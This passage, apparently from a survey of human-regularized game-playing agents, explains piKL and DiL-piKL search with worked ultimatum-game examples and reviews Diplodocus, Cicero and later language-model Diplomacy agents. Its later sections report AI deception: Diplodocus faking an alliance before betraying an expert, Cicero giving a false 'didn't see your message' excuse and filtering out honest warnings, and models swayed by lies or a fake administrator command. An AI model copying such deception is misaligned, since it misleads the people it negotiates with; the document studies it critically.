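For example, suppose only four recorded sellers demanded $800 of a $1,000 surplus, and by chance three of them got it. The imitation policy learns to accept this demand 75% of the time. A seller trained against it earns an average of $600 by demanding $800, compared with $470 by demanding half, which 94% of buyers accept. If only 45% of real buyers would accept the $800 demand, the seller averages $360 with them. An agent that can choose among hundreds of demands is more likely to find one whose acceptance rate is too high in the data. More recordings would reduce this kind of error, but they wouldn't remove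 a bias shared by the whole collection, such as the workers' haste to finish.

In Diplomacy, the imitation policy blunders more than people do. This matters most in positions that require exact play, such as defending a stalemate line, which is a chain of units that can hold off any attack if its owner gives the right orders. If the imitation policy often gives the wrong orders, BRBot will learn that attacking the line is worthwhile and will overrate such attacks against competent people. Bakhtin and colleagues also note that a best response to imitation may do particularly well against pure imitation policies and less well against everyone else.

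BRBot averaged 18% in the mixed population, slightly less than DNVI-NPU. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed BRBot's games against people without knowing which agent they were judging. Two called its ability to cooperate poor. The third praised some of its signals but complained that it made friendly moves toward all the other powers at once, which is "equivalent to not indicating anything at all". It sometimes supported moves that would have taken its own supply centers.

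BRBot still scored above an equal share in its games with people. Experts found its tactics decent when it didn't have to work with anyone, and a Diplomacy player can gain a lot without cooperating. A negotiation agent can't make up for poor cooperation by acting alone.

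## How can search be kept close to human behavior?

Freezing the proposals, as in DNVI-NPU, limits a Diplomacy agent's drift from human play but doesn't stop it. Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, penalizes the agent for departing from human play, so that it departs only when the gain outweighs the penalty. The penalty is applied during search, the calculation a program makes in the current position before it chooses a move. piKL needs no further training once the imitation policy and the value network exist, and a designer can make the agent more or less human-like by changing one number.

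### The penalty

The imitation policy, written τ, stays fixed and serves as the anchor policy. Each player then looks for the policy π that maximizes

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ).

Here u(π) is the player's average payoff against the other players' policies, and lambda (λ) is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the anchor:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)).

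The sum runs over all actions a, and the logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and large if the agent often does something that people rarely do.

In an invented example, a proposer in the ultimatum game divides $10 and can keep $5, $6 or $9. People keep these amounts with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The responder accepts everything, and lambda is 1. A proposer that copies people earns $5.55 on average and has no penalty. One that always keeps $9 has a penalty of log(1/0.05), or 3.0, which leaves 6.0. The best policy keeps $5 about 14% of the time, $6 about 22% and $9 about 64%. It earns $7.77 on average and has a penalty of 1.32, which leaves 6.45.

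These percentages come from a short formula. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise U. This means that Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action, where Q(a) is the action's average payoff. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand sides still have to be divided by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

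Lambda sets how much extra payoff it takes to offset human habit. In the example, people keep $5 twelve times as often as $9. The agent will choose the two equally often only if keeping $9 is worth about 2.5λ (λ log 12) more than keeping $5. With a lambda of 1, the $4 difference is more than enough. With a lambda of 5, keeping $9 would have to be worth $12.42 more, which exceeds the whole sum.

When several players choose at once, each player's payoffs depend on the others' policies. piKL therefore computes all the policies together, using a modified version of the hedge algorithm. In each round, every player draws an action from its current policy and updates Q(a), the average payoff that each of its own actions would have earned so far against the others' draws. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the player then sets

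π(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)).

κ keeps the policy from reacting too strongly to the first few rounds and shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, the update is the same as the shorter formula. The update is ordinary hedge when lambda is zero, but when lambda is very large, the payoffs no longer matter and the agent plays the anchor policy. In a real game, the agent uses its average policy over all the rounds.

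### The penalty and the partner

Real responders reject some offers. Suppose people accept with probability 0.95 when the proposer keeps $5, 0.80 when it keeps $6 and 0.10 when it keeps $9. The proposer then earns an average of $4.75, $4.80 and $0.90, respectively. The table compares agents that assume different responders, and the last column shows what each agent would earn with real people.

| Assumed responder | Lambda | Keeps $5 | Keeps $6 | Keeps $9 | Income with people |
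|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copies people) | – | 60% | 35% | 5% | $4.58 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 14% | 22% | 64% | $2.31 |
| Accepts everything | 5 | 53% | 38% | 10% | $4.39 |
| Accepts as people do | 1 | 62% | 38% | 0.1% | $4.76 |
| Accepts as people do | 5 | 61% | 36% | 2% | $4.68 |

For the agent with the wrong responder model, a heavier penalty reduces the damage only by moving the agent back toward imitation. No value of lambda lets it earn more than the $4.58 that imitation earns. With the right responder model, even a light penalty is enough, because the model makes demanding $9 unprofitable. A human-like model of the partner can therefore matter more than a penalty on the agent's own behavior.

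piKL gives every simulated player an anchor and a penalty, so it can supply such a model, provided that the simulated partner's lambda is high enough. Consider a responder who is offered $1, which people accept 10% of the time. According to the formula, the simulated responder accepts it 12% of the time with a lambda of 5, 23% with a lambda of 1, and more than 99.9% with a lambda of 0.1. At the low setting, the responder is again the money-maximizing copy from ordinary self-play, and demanding $9 looks profitable.

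A designer who wants a reward-seeking agent therefore needs a low lambda for the agent and a higher one for the people it will meet. Jacob and colleagues gave all players the same lambda, while Bakhtin and colleagues used separate values in a later version, DiL-piKL. The responder's choice is simple because the offer has already been made. Jacob and colleagues designed the algorithm for a single round of simultaneous choices and left games with several rounds, such as haggling, to future work.

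### An anchor without human data

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL approaches a quantal response equilibrium, a model that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this equilibrium, players make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the ones that reduce their payoff more, and they take each other's mistakes into account. With this uniform anchor and a lambda of 1, the proposer who faces realistic responders would keep $5 about 48% of the time, $6 about 51% and $9 about 1%.

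The model allows for some rejections in the ultimatum game, since a responder who turns down $1 loses little. But if responders care only about money, accepting always pays more than rejecting, so the model can never predict that they reject an offer more than half the time. Most people, however, reject offers of 20% or less. An anchor learned from people reproduces these rejections, whatever the reason for them.

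### Chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues first tested the idea in chess and Go. Nobody has to accept anything in these games, but they show whether search with a human anchor can produce play that is both strong and human-like. The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores one line of play at a time. At each position, the search tries the move with the highest value of

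Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1).

Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves. Moves that people often play get a larger bonus, which shrinks as the search tries them again. The final policy plays each move in proportion to how often the search tried it.

A 2020 proof shows that this procedure approximately maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, whose weight lambda is about c/√N. The search ran 50 times per move, so lambda was about c/7, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The table shows the results for Maia1900, which imitates players rated between 1900 and 1999.

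| c | Approximate lambda | Human moves predicted | Score against plain Maia1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 54.0% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% |

Reducing the penalty made the program both stronger and better at predicting people until lambda reached about 0.3. Reducing it further continued to make the program stronger but made it less human-like. The gain in accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points, but that is well above the standard error of about 0.1. In Go, the best setting raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%.

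The gains were largest where people have the most reason to calculate ahead. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points for Maia1100, which imitates weaker players. For Maia1900, which imitates stronger ones, it rose by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in the slowest games tested. This supports the explanation that imitation policies play worse than strong players because they don't search. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people, so they couldn't measure how much search narrows the gap in strength.

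### Diplomacy

In no-press Diplomacy, the program searches on each turn much as DORA does, but it uses networks trained on human games and runs 512 rounds of the modified hedge algorithm instead of regret matching. It considers up to 30 of the most probable sets of orders for each player.

The table shows how agents with different lambdas scored in two tests. In the first, one agent played against six copies of the imitation policy. In the second, each game drew its players at random from a pool of eight programs, including human-like policies and strong search agents. An equal share of the score among seven players is 14.3%.

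| Lambda | Score among six imitation policies | Score in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| 0 (ordinary hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% |

Jacob and colleagues also measured how well the agents predicted individual orders in 226 human games. With a lambda of 0.1, the agent was about as accurate as the imitation policy and scored more than 1.4 times as much. With a lambda of 0.001, it beat unpenalized search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

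The evidence for a higher score is strongest among imitation policies, where the gap between 52.7% and 46.5% is about two and a half times its standard error. In the mixed pool, the gap is 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The agent also scored lower in this pool when it imitated people closely. With a lambda of 0.1, it earned barely more than an equal share, about half as much as with a lambda of 0.001. Unlike in chess, no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone.

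### Why a mild penalty can raise the score

A penalty for departing from human behavior can raise the agent's score, because the value network makes errors and the other players don't follow the equilibrium that the search computes. If the search had perfect information about payoffs and the other players, the penalty could only lower the score, since it restricts the agent.

With a lambda of 0.001, the penalty matters only when the choice is close. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1. If people choose one order ten times as often as another, the rarer order needs an advantage of 0.001 × log 10, or about 0.0023, to be equally likely, which is less than a quarter of a percentage point of the final score. The agent still takes any clear gain, but when two plans look almost equally good, it picks the one that people usually follow. This can help with conventions, because the value network may score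 two attacks equally even though an ally is likely to support only one of them. With a lambda of 0.1, the rarer order needs an advantage of 23 percentage points, so the agent gives up large gains to stay close to human play.

The penalty also limits the effect of errors in the estimated values. An agent that seeks only reward, like BRBot, tends to pick orders whose value it overestimates. People's usual choices are a second source of evidence about which orders are good, and they help the agent avoid the overestimated ones.

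A third benefit is that the simulated opponents behave more like the real ones, as in the $10 example. The Diplomacy results don't show how much each effect contributed, because a single lambda controlled all of them.

A Hanabi experiment by Jacob and colleagues isolates how much it matters to be predictable to a partner. They trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games. Before each move, their search agent simulates how the game might continue, assuming its partner will follow the imitation policy. When both players are search agents, this assumption is less accurate the more they depart from that policy.

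| Lambda | One search agent and one imitation policy | Two search agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.56 | 20.23 |
| 0.5 | 21.16 | 23.11 |
| 2 | 17.71 | 21.63 |
| 10 | 11.04 | 15.23 |

Without a penalty, adding a second search agent slightly lowered the score. With a penalty weight (lambda) of 0.5, adding one raised the score by almost two points, because each agent stayed close to the other's predictions. A similar effect is plausible in bargaining, since past negotiations contain little evidence of how people respond to unusual offers.

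Two imitation policies averaged 8.81 points, compared with 15.88 for the people in the training games. With a penalty weight (lambda) of 10, two search agents came close to the human average while predicting human moves about as well as the imitation policy. With a lambda of 0.5, accuracy in predicting human moves was 56.0%, compared with 63.6% for the imitation policy and 25.3% for search without a penalty. The programs' scores all come from games they played with each other.

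### Choosing lambda

Lambda has the same units as the payoff, so a lambda that works in one game has to be rescaled for a game with a different range of payoffs. Jacob and colleagues used much larger lambdas in Hanabi than in Diplomacy because values in their Hanabi search can range from −25 to 25. An agent that uses a lambda of 1 to divide $10 would need a lambda of 100 to behave the same way when dividing $1,000.

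No formula gives the best lambda, and the right choice depends on what the policy is for. If the policy has to simulate people, a designer can try several values and keep the one that best predicts human actions in games held back from training. The best lambda also varies with the people being simulated. In chess, it was about 0.7 for players rated around 1100 and 1500 and about 0.3 for those rated around 1900, so stronger players seem to respond to smaller differences in value between moves.

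The agent's own lambda should be chosen by how much the agent earns with it, and results from the mixed pool show that this depends strongly on the opponents. A lambda of 0.1 looks like an improvement against six imitation policies but is a poor choice against strong players. A negotiation agent's opponents are people, so the final choice of lambda needs tests with them.

The best lambda can also change within a game. Bakhtin and colleagues set their agent's lambda to 0.01 on the first turn and 0.0001 afterward, so that its openings would be varied and similar to people's. A negotiation agent could use a higher lambda for its first offer, when a strange demand might end the talks, although none of these experiments tested this.

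### When human data are thin

The piKL formula treats the anchor's probabilities as exact, even if they come from a handful of examples. If the anchor makes an action ten times too rare, the effect is the same as underestimating the action's value by λ log 10, or about 2.3λ, so errors in the anchor do more harm when λ is high. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it. Suppose the proposer could also keep $7, but none of 20 recorded people did. An anchor that copies these frequencies would prevent the agent from ever asking for $7, however much it might earn. Neural networks rarely give a probability of exactly zero, but considering only the 30 most probable sets of orders in Diplomacy has a similar effect.

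The penalty can also be reversed to KL(τ ‖ π), which averages over what people do instead of what the agent does. Tree search implicitly uses this version. If the agent asks for $7 half the time and otherwise copies people, the piKL penalty is infinite, but the reversed penalty is only log 2, or 0.69. The reversed penalty is infinite if the agent never does something that people do. Jacob and colleagues found that the direction made little difference in their experiments, but they had large collections of human games.

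In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data an anchor needs for self-driving cars. They applied the reversed penalty, with a lambda of 0.075, during self-play training instead of during search. Their simulated drivers received a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The anchors were trained on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving, and the drivers then practiced with copies of themselves for the equivalent of about 63 years.

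To test them, the researchers put one trained driver into recorded traffic, where every other car repeated what its human driver had done. In the table, a trip succeeds if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving in the anchor | Successful trips, anchor alone | Successful trips, trained driver | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
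| None | – | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 24.2% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37.1% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 53.8% | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 66.6% | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Thirty minutes of data, in 200 nine-second recordings, cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. More data brought little further reduction. With only 10 minutes, at-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose and fewer trips succeeded. Every anchor also made the car leave the road slightly more often.

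The 30-minute anchor was a poor driver by itself, completing barely a third of its trips. It was still useful because the car learned to avoid crashes through self-play, and the anchor only had to influence its driving style. The penalized drivers kept larger distances, yielded at intersections and took 64 steps per trip on average, compared with 38 without the penalty. But in the 200 scenes with the most crossing traffic, drivers with anchors of 30 minutes or more caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of trips.

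*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, a model trained on recorded traffic. The anchor sees the whole scene, while each simulated driver sees only its surroundings. The paper's realism score measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings in features such as speed and distance to other cars. Plain self-play scored 0.710, an earlier method with a simpler anchor scored 0.716, and SPACeR scored 0.741. Using a weaker anchor, which scored only 0.636 by itself, lowered SPACeR's score only slightly, to 0.732.

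They also compared the KL penalty with a simpler reward, the log probability of the agent's action under the anchor. When each was added to the reward for reaching the goal, the KL penalty gave a realism score of 0.73 and the log-probability reward gave 0.69, slightly lower than the score with no human-likeness term. The $10 example may explain the difference. With realistic responders and a weight of 1, the log-probability reward would make the proposer keep $5 every time, because that has the highest total of payoff and log probability. The KL penalty also rewards variety, so the agent mixes $5 and $6 much as people do.

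These results are encouraging for negotiations with few transcripts, but driving is an easier case. All drivers want to avoid a crash, and the simulation defines what counts as one. An agent can therefore learn most of the skill through self-play and needs human data mainly to learn which habits to follow. In bargaining, it also has to learn from the data which offers people refuse, and recorded negotiations contain few refusals.

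## Do agents trained this way do well with human players?

A reward-seeking agent needs a lower lambda than the people it plays against. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called Diplodocus on this principle and entered it in a tournament with human players.

### A mixture of simulated players

Their search method is DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of search, every simulated player draws a lambda at random from a fixed list and follows the piKL formula, which weighs an action's value against how often people choose it. The simulated players therefore vary in how much they favor common human choices over high-value actions.

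In an invented example, people choose a rare order 10% of the time and the usual one 90%. The table shows how often simulated players would choose the rare order, depending on how much it changes their expected final score.

| Effect of the rare order | Lambda 0.1 | Lambda 0.01 | Equal mixture of the two | Single lambda of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 5 percentage points | 15% | 94% | 55% | 58% |
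| Loses 20 percentage points | 1.5% | almost never | 0.7% | 0.0005% |

The mixture and the single lambda give similar probabilities for the good order. But under the single lambda the blunder almost never happens, while under the mixture it still happens about once in 135 turns. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest this makes the mixture a more robust model of different playing styles, and found it performed better in practice.

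The agent itself plays with a low lambda, usually 0.0001. The simulated players don't know this and respond to the agent as if it were an ordinary member of the population. By changing the two settings separately, a designer can move between several of the methods described so far:

| Lambda of the simulated players | Agent's own lambda | What the agent plays |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Very high | The imitation policy |
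| Very high | Zero | A best response to the imitation policy, like BRBot |
| Zero | Zero | An equilibrium without human data, like DORA |
| A mixture | Low | A strong reply to players who are human-like but make fewer blunders |

Correcting the blunders of simulated players is safe only if the search uses the right payoffs. It does in Diplomacy, but in the ultimatum game, a search that counts only money treats refusing a low offer as a blunder. In the earlier $10 example, an equal mixture of responders with lambdas of 5 and 0.1 would accept a $1 offer 56% of the time, compared with 10% for people. Demanding $9 would then look slightly better than proposing an even split.

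### Training with human-like continuations

Diplodocus trains much as DORA does, with a proposal network and a value network that learn from each turn's search. But its search uses DiL-piKL, anchored to a fixed imitation policy, instead of regret matching.

The anchor never changes, so each search pulls the players toward human play, however long training lasts. The value network therefore learns what a position is worth when strong but human-like players continue from it.

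Suppose, for example, that the defender of a stalemate line has to give exactly the right orders for five turns, and the imitation policy does so 80% of the time on each turn. The line then holds only 33% of the time, so attacking it looks worthwhile. If a mistake lowers the final score by 20 percentage points, simulated players with an equal mixture of lambdas 0.1 and 0.01 get the orders right 98% of the time on each turn. The line then holds 92% of the time, and the value network learns that the attack usually fails.

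Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low, whose simulated players had lambdas of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High, whose simulated players had lambdas of 0.01 and 0.1. As training went on, Diplodocus-High scored higher against human-like programs while still predicting human moves well. DORA and DNVI, which trained without a penalty, did far worse on both measures.

In games with a mixed population of programs, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, with standard errors of 1 point, compared with 20% for DNVI-NPU and 18% for BRBot. However, five of the eight programs in the population used DiL-piKL themselves, so the results may have favored agents that play similarly.

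### The Diplodocus tournament

The researchers recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, through Diplomacy mailing lists and a website for online games. The participants played 200 games of no-press Diplomacy, each with six people and one agent. Diplodocus-Low, Diplodocus-High, BRBot and DORA played 50 games each. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that each game included an agent but not which player it was, so they couldn't team up against it.

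The table shows the agents and two of the people. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played.

| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 6 points | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
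| A person with 57 games | 57 | 22% | 3 points | 5 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

Two other people averaged 35% and 29%, but they played only two games and one game.

Both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above an equal share. Diplodocus-High also beat DORA by 14 points, with a standard error of 5 for the difference. Training with human data therefore helped in games with people as well as in games with programs.

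The tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot, the simpler best response to imitation. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6. If the true gap is 4 points, each agent would need about 400 games for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty about BRBot, and also that the results don't prove Diplodocus is stronger than the best human players. The evidence that Diplodocus beats BRBot comes mainly from the games between programs.

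The conditions were also unusual. The researchers paid people by the hour rather than by results so nobody would profit from colluding, but this also removed any financial reason to win. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the announced rules allowed. The agents had trained for those rules, and nobody knows how the error affected the scores.

### Would experts want it as a partner?

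The three experts who judged BRBot's games also reviewed the other agents, again without knowing which was which. Each expert saw seven games per agent, and no two experts saw the same games.

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Most human-like | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
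| Preferred partner | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts preferred a version of Diplodocus, but they disagreed about each version. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while Expert 2 called it very weak and poor at cooperating. Expert 1 would least like to work with Diplodocus-High, which seemed "very much in it for itself", while Expert 3 thought Diplodocus-High cooperated well but complained that it kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined. There were only seven games per agent, so some of the disagreement may come from which games the experts saw.

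The experts agreed that DORA was weak. One said it failed to account for vindictiveness, and another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. A bargaining agent with the same fault would make an insulting offer and expect the other person to overlook the insult.

Diplodocus could win a human player's trust and then exploit it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game it played against Markus Zijlstra, an expert player. Diplodocus played Italy and moved into one of Zijlstra's Austrian home centers, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units, which had no tactical use but suggested an alliance. Once Zijlstra began to cooperate and left an opening, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

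In an anonymous game, such a betrayal has no consequences after the game ends. Diplodocus was rewarded for its score in each game, so its training gave it no incentive to protect a reputation. A company that buys from the same supplier every year has a reputation to protect, so it would have to include future dealings in the agent's reward.

### Cicero: from planned moves to messages

Later in 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, presented Meta's agent Cicero, which plays the ordinary game with private messages. Before each set of orders, Cicero negotiates with the other players in English. It goes through these steps:

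1. An imitation policy uses the board and Cicero's conversation with another player to predict what the two will do.
2. DiL-piKL uses this prediction as an anchor and adjusts it if a player would gain by doing something else.
3. Cicero chooses its own orders a by maximizing u(a) + λ log τ(a), where u(a) is their expected value, τ(a) is their probability under the imitation policy, and λ is 0.003.
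4. From the orders that the other player is likely to give, Cicero selects those that would help it most. These orders and its own form the "intent" of the message.
5. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages that fit the intent.
6. Filters remove unsuitable messages.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when time runs out. It uses a lower lambda for choosing its own moves (0.003) than for predicting other players' moves, so a promise affects what Cicero expects its partner to do more than what Cicero does.

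To train the language model, the researchers needed to know the plan behind each recorded message. Players sometimes lie or change their minds, so the orders they gave afterward weren't a reliable guide. The researchers instead trained a second model to predict orders from conversations that seemed truthful, and used it to label the messages. The labels matched the content of 97% of messages in a small test, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The language model then learned to write each message from its label, the earlier conversation and the board. For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the partner's help, it might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

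Experts rated messages for 126 game situations before any filtering:

| Information given to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Cicero's plans also depend on what other players write. In one situation, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. If England agreed, Cicero predicted that England would retreat 85% of the time, and pulled back its fleet. If England refused, Cicero predicted an attack about 90% of the time and kept its defenses in place. If England agreed only if Cicero left two provinces, Cicero pulled back the fleet but kept its armies on the coast, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable. A negotiation agent also needs to be able to take an offer seriously without accepting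 all its terms.

The researchers anchored self-play training to a model of the orders that all players give together, which already reflects the agreements people reach by talking. They didn't simulate conversations during training because that would have taken too much computation.

The filters catch many of the remaining errors. One group of 16 classifiers detected 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' behavior and removed those that would hurt Cicero, for example by revealing an attack. 62% of the time, experts preferred the messages that passed this filter to those it removed.

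Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know an agent was taking part. Its average score was 25.8%, which ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its opponents averaged 12.4%, so Bakhtin and colleagues report that it more than doubled their score. But the seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so a high score for Cicero lowers its opponents' average. A better comparison is 14.3%, the score each player would get if all seven shared equally.

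### Did Cicero win by negotiating?

Diplodocus scored about as much as Cicero without sending any messages. The players and conditions differed, so the comparison proves little, but it raises the question of how much Cicero's messages contributed to its score.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much messages matter in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were either normal, limited to game moves, or taken at random from old games. Messages limited to game moves helped most, but gained only 0.2 supply centers more than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. The content of messages therefore mattered little among copies of Cicero, but people might treat a player who sends nonsense quite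 differently.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The copies may also have cooperated more easily with each other than with people.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating, and took Cicero's planned orders from its records. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient switched to a move the sender had suggested.

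| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

When the recipient was human, Cicero was about half as persuasive as people were. The human players knew that they were playing with an agent and became good at identifying it, so some may have ignored its suggestions because they came from an agent. The results still suggest that Cicero owed its success more to tactics than to persuasion.

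### Honesty and trust

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". Wongkamjan and colleagues searched for broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it. They found these in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases their program flagged were real, so the exact rates are uncertain.

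People nevertheless suspected Cicero more. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. By their own account, they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they correctly identified only five lies by other people. But a negotiator that seems dishonest may lose a deal even if all its promises are sincere.

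Keeping to its stated plans also didn't make Cicero fully honest. According to Zijlstra, who helped develop it, Cicero often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray. The language model produced honest messages about the attack, but the filter that estimates a message's effect removed them all.

When Cicero still planned to work with a player it had just annoyed, it often opened the next round with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra assumes that it learned this from people, who often write it after a silence. Players usually forgave Cicero unless it repeated the excuse. The excuse was false, since Cicero updates its plan after every message it receives. Cicero's filters compare messages with planned moves, so a false statement about the past can pass. A bargaining agent with similar filters could keep every promise about price and still give a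 false reason for not answering an earlier offer.

Cicero also plans its messages only around the current turn's orders, and doesn't model how a message will affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game.

### Later agents, mostly tested on programs

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a general language model to play no-press Diplomacy. They had the imitation policy DipNet play games and used piKL to estimate the value of the possible orders. The language model then learned to favor the orders piKL would choose. It picks orders for one unit at a time, so it never has to compare every combination of orders.

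DipLLM needed both its training and its method of choosing orders one at a time to play well. Against six copies of DipNet, it scored 29.4%, compared with 9.9% without the training and 0.8% when it had to choose all its orders at once. In a mixed pool of programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with search switched off for both. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data. All its opponents were programs, so the results don't show whether people would cooperate with it.

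Language models can now play Diplomacy with messages without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues had a range of models play France against six copies of a small language model. Larger models generally did better, although the game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders they gave. Negotiating didn't always help the stronger player. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2 in games without messages, but the two scored about the same in games with messages. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations may have made it reluctant to attack its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also found that negotiation could disrupt the planning of some strong models of the time.

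Duffy and colleagues' persuasion test shows why programs are poor substitutes for people. Other models tried to persuade copies of a small language model to become less hostile. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best of these tactics and changed attitudes more than twice as much. A person would probably not obey such a command, so an agent trained with these partners could learn tactics that fail with people.

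Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared the messages of people and language models. They counted eight tactics, including reasoning, compliments and apologies, and found that the models used them in different proportions from people. Training the models on 18,420 messages from players who had just gained territory narrowed the gap. The researchers didn't test the trained models in games, so it isn't known whether the training helped them play better.

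The closest recent test with people used a different game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a four-player game of conquest in which players negotiate privately and can break their agreements. Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each with one person against three language models. The models had instructions but no special training for the game. People won 41.5% of the games. A mix of language models playing from the same starting positions against other models won 22.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, won 44.6%. Gemini's result came from games against other models, so it doesn't show that Gemini would do as well against people.

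The people bargained harder than the models. They accepted 56% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 80% for Gemini, and rarely promised to send troops to help an opponent. When O'Neill and colleagues told the mixed group of models to negotiate more aggressively, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. These gains, too, came in games against other language models, which accept offers more readily than people do.

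## Which guarantees survive when a policy is pulled toward human play?

Unlike tournament results, a theorem can cover opponents the agent has never played, but only in the kind of game its proof assumes. piKL and DiL-piKL are search methods that penalize an agent for departing from human play. Some of the main theorems about them hold in any game, including a negotiation, and others hold only in two-player zero-sum games.

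| Result | Scope |
|---|---|
| Regret is low when the payoff includes the penalty | Any game |
| The agent stays within a certain distance of the anchor policy | Any game |
| The players' average policies approximate a Nash equilibrium | Two-player zero-sum games |
| The policies themselves settle down, not just their averages | Two-player zero-sum games |

### What holds in any game

Subtracting the penalty from each player's reward gives a modified game. In the original game, only the reward counts.

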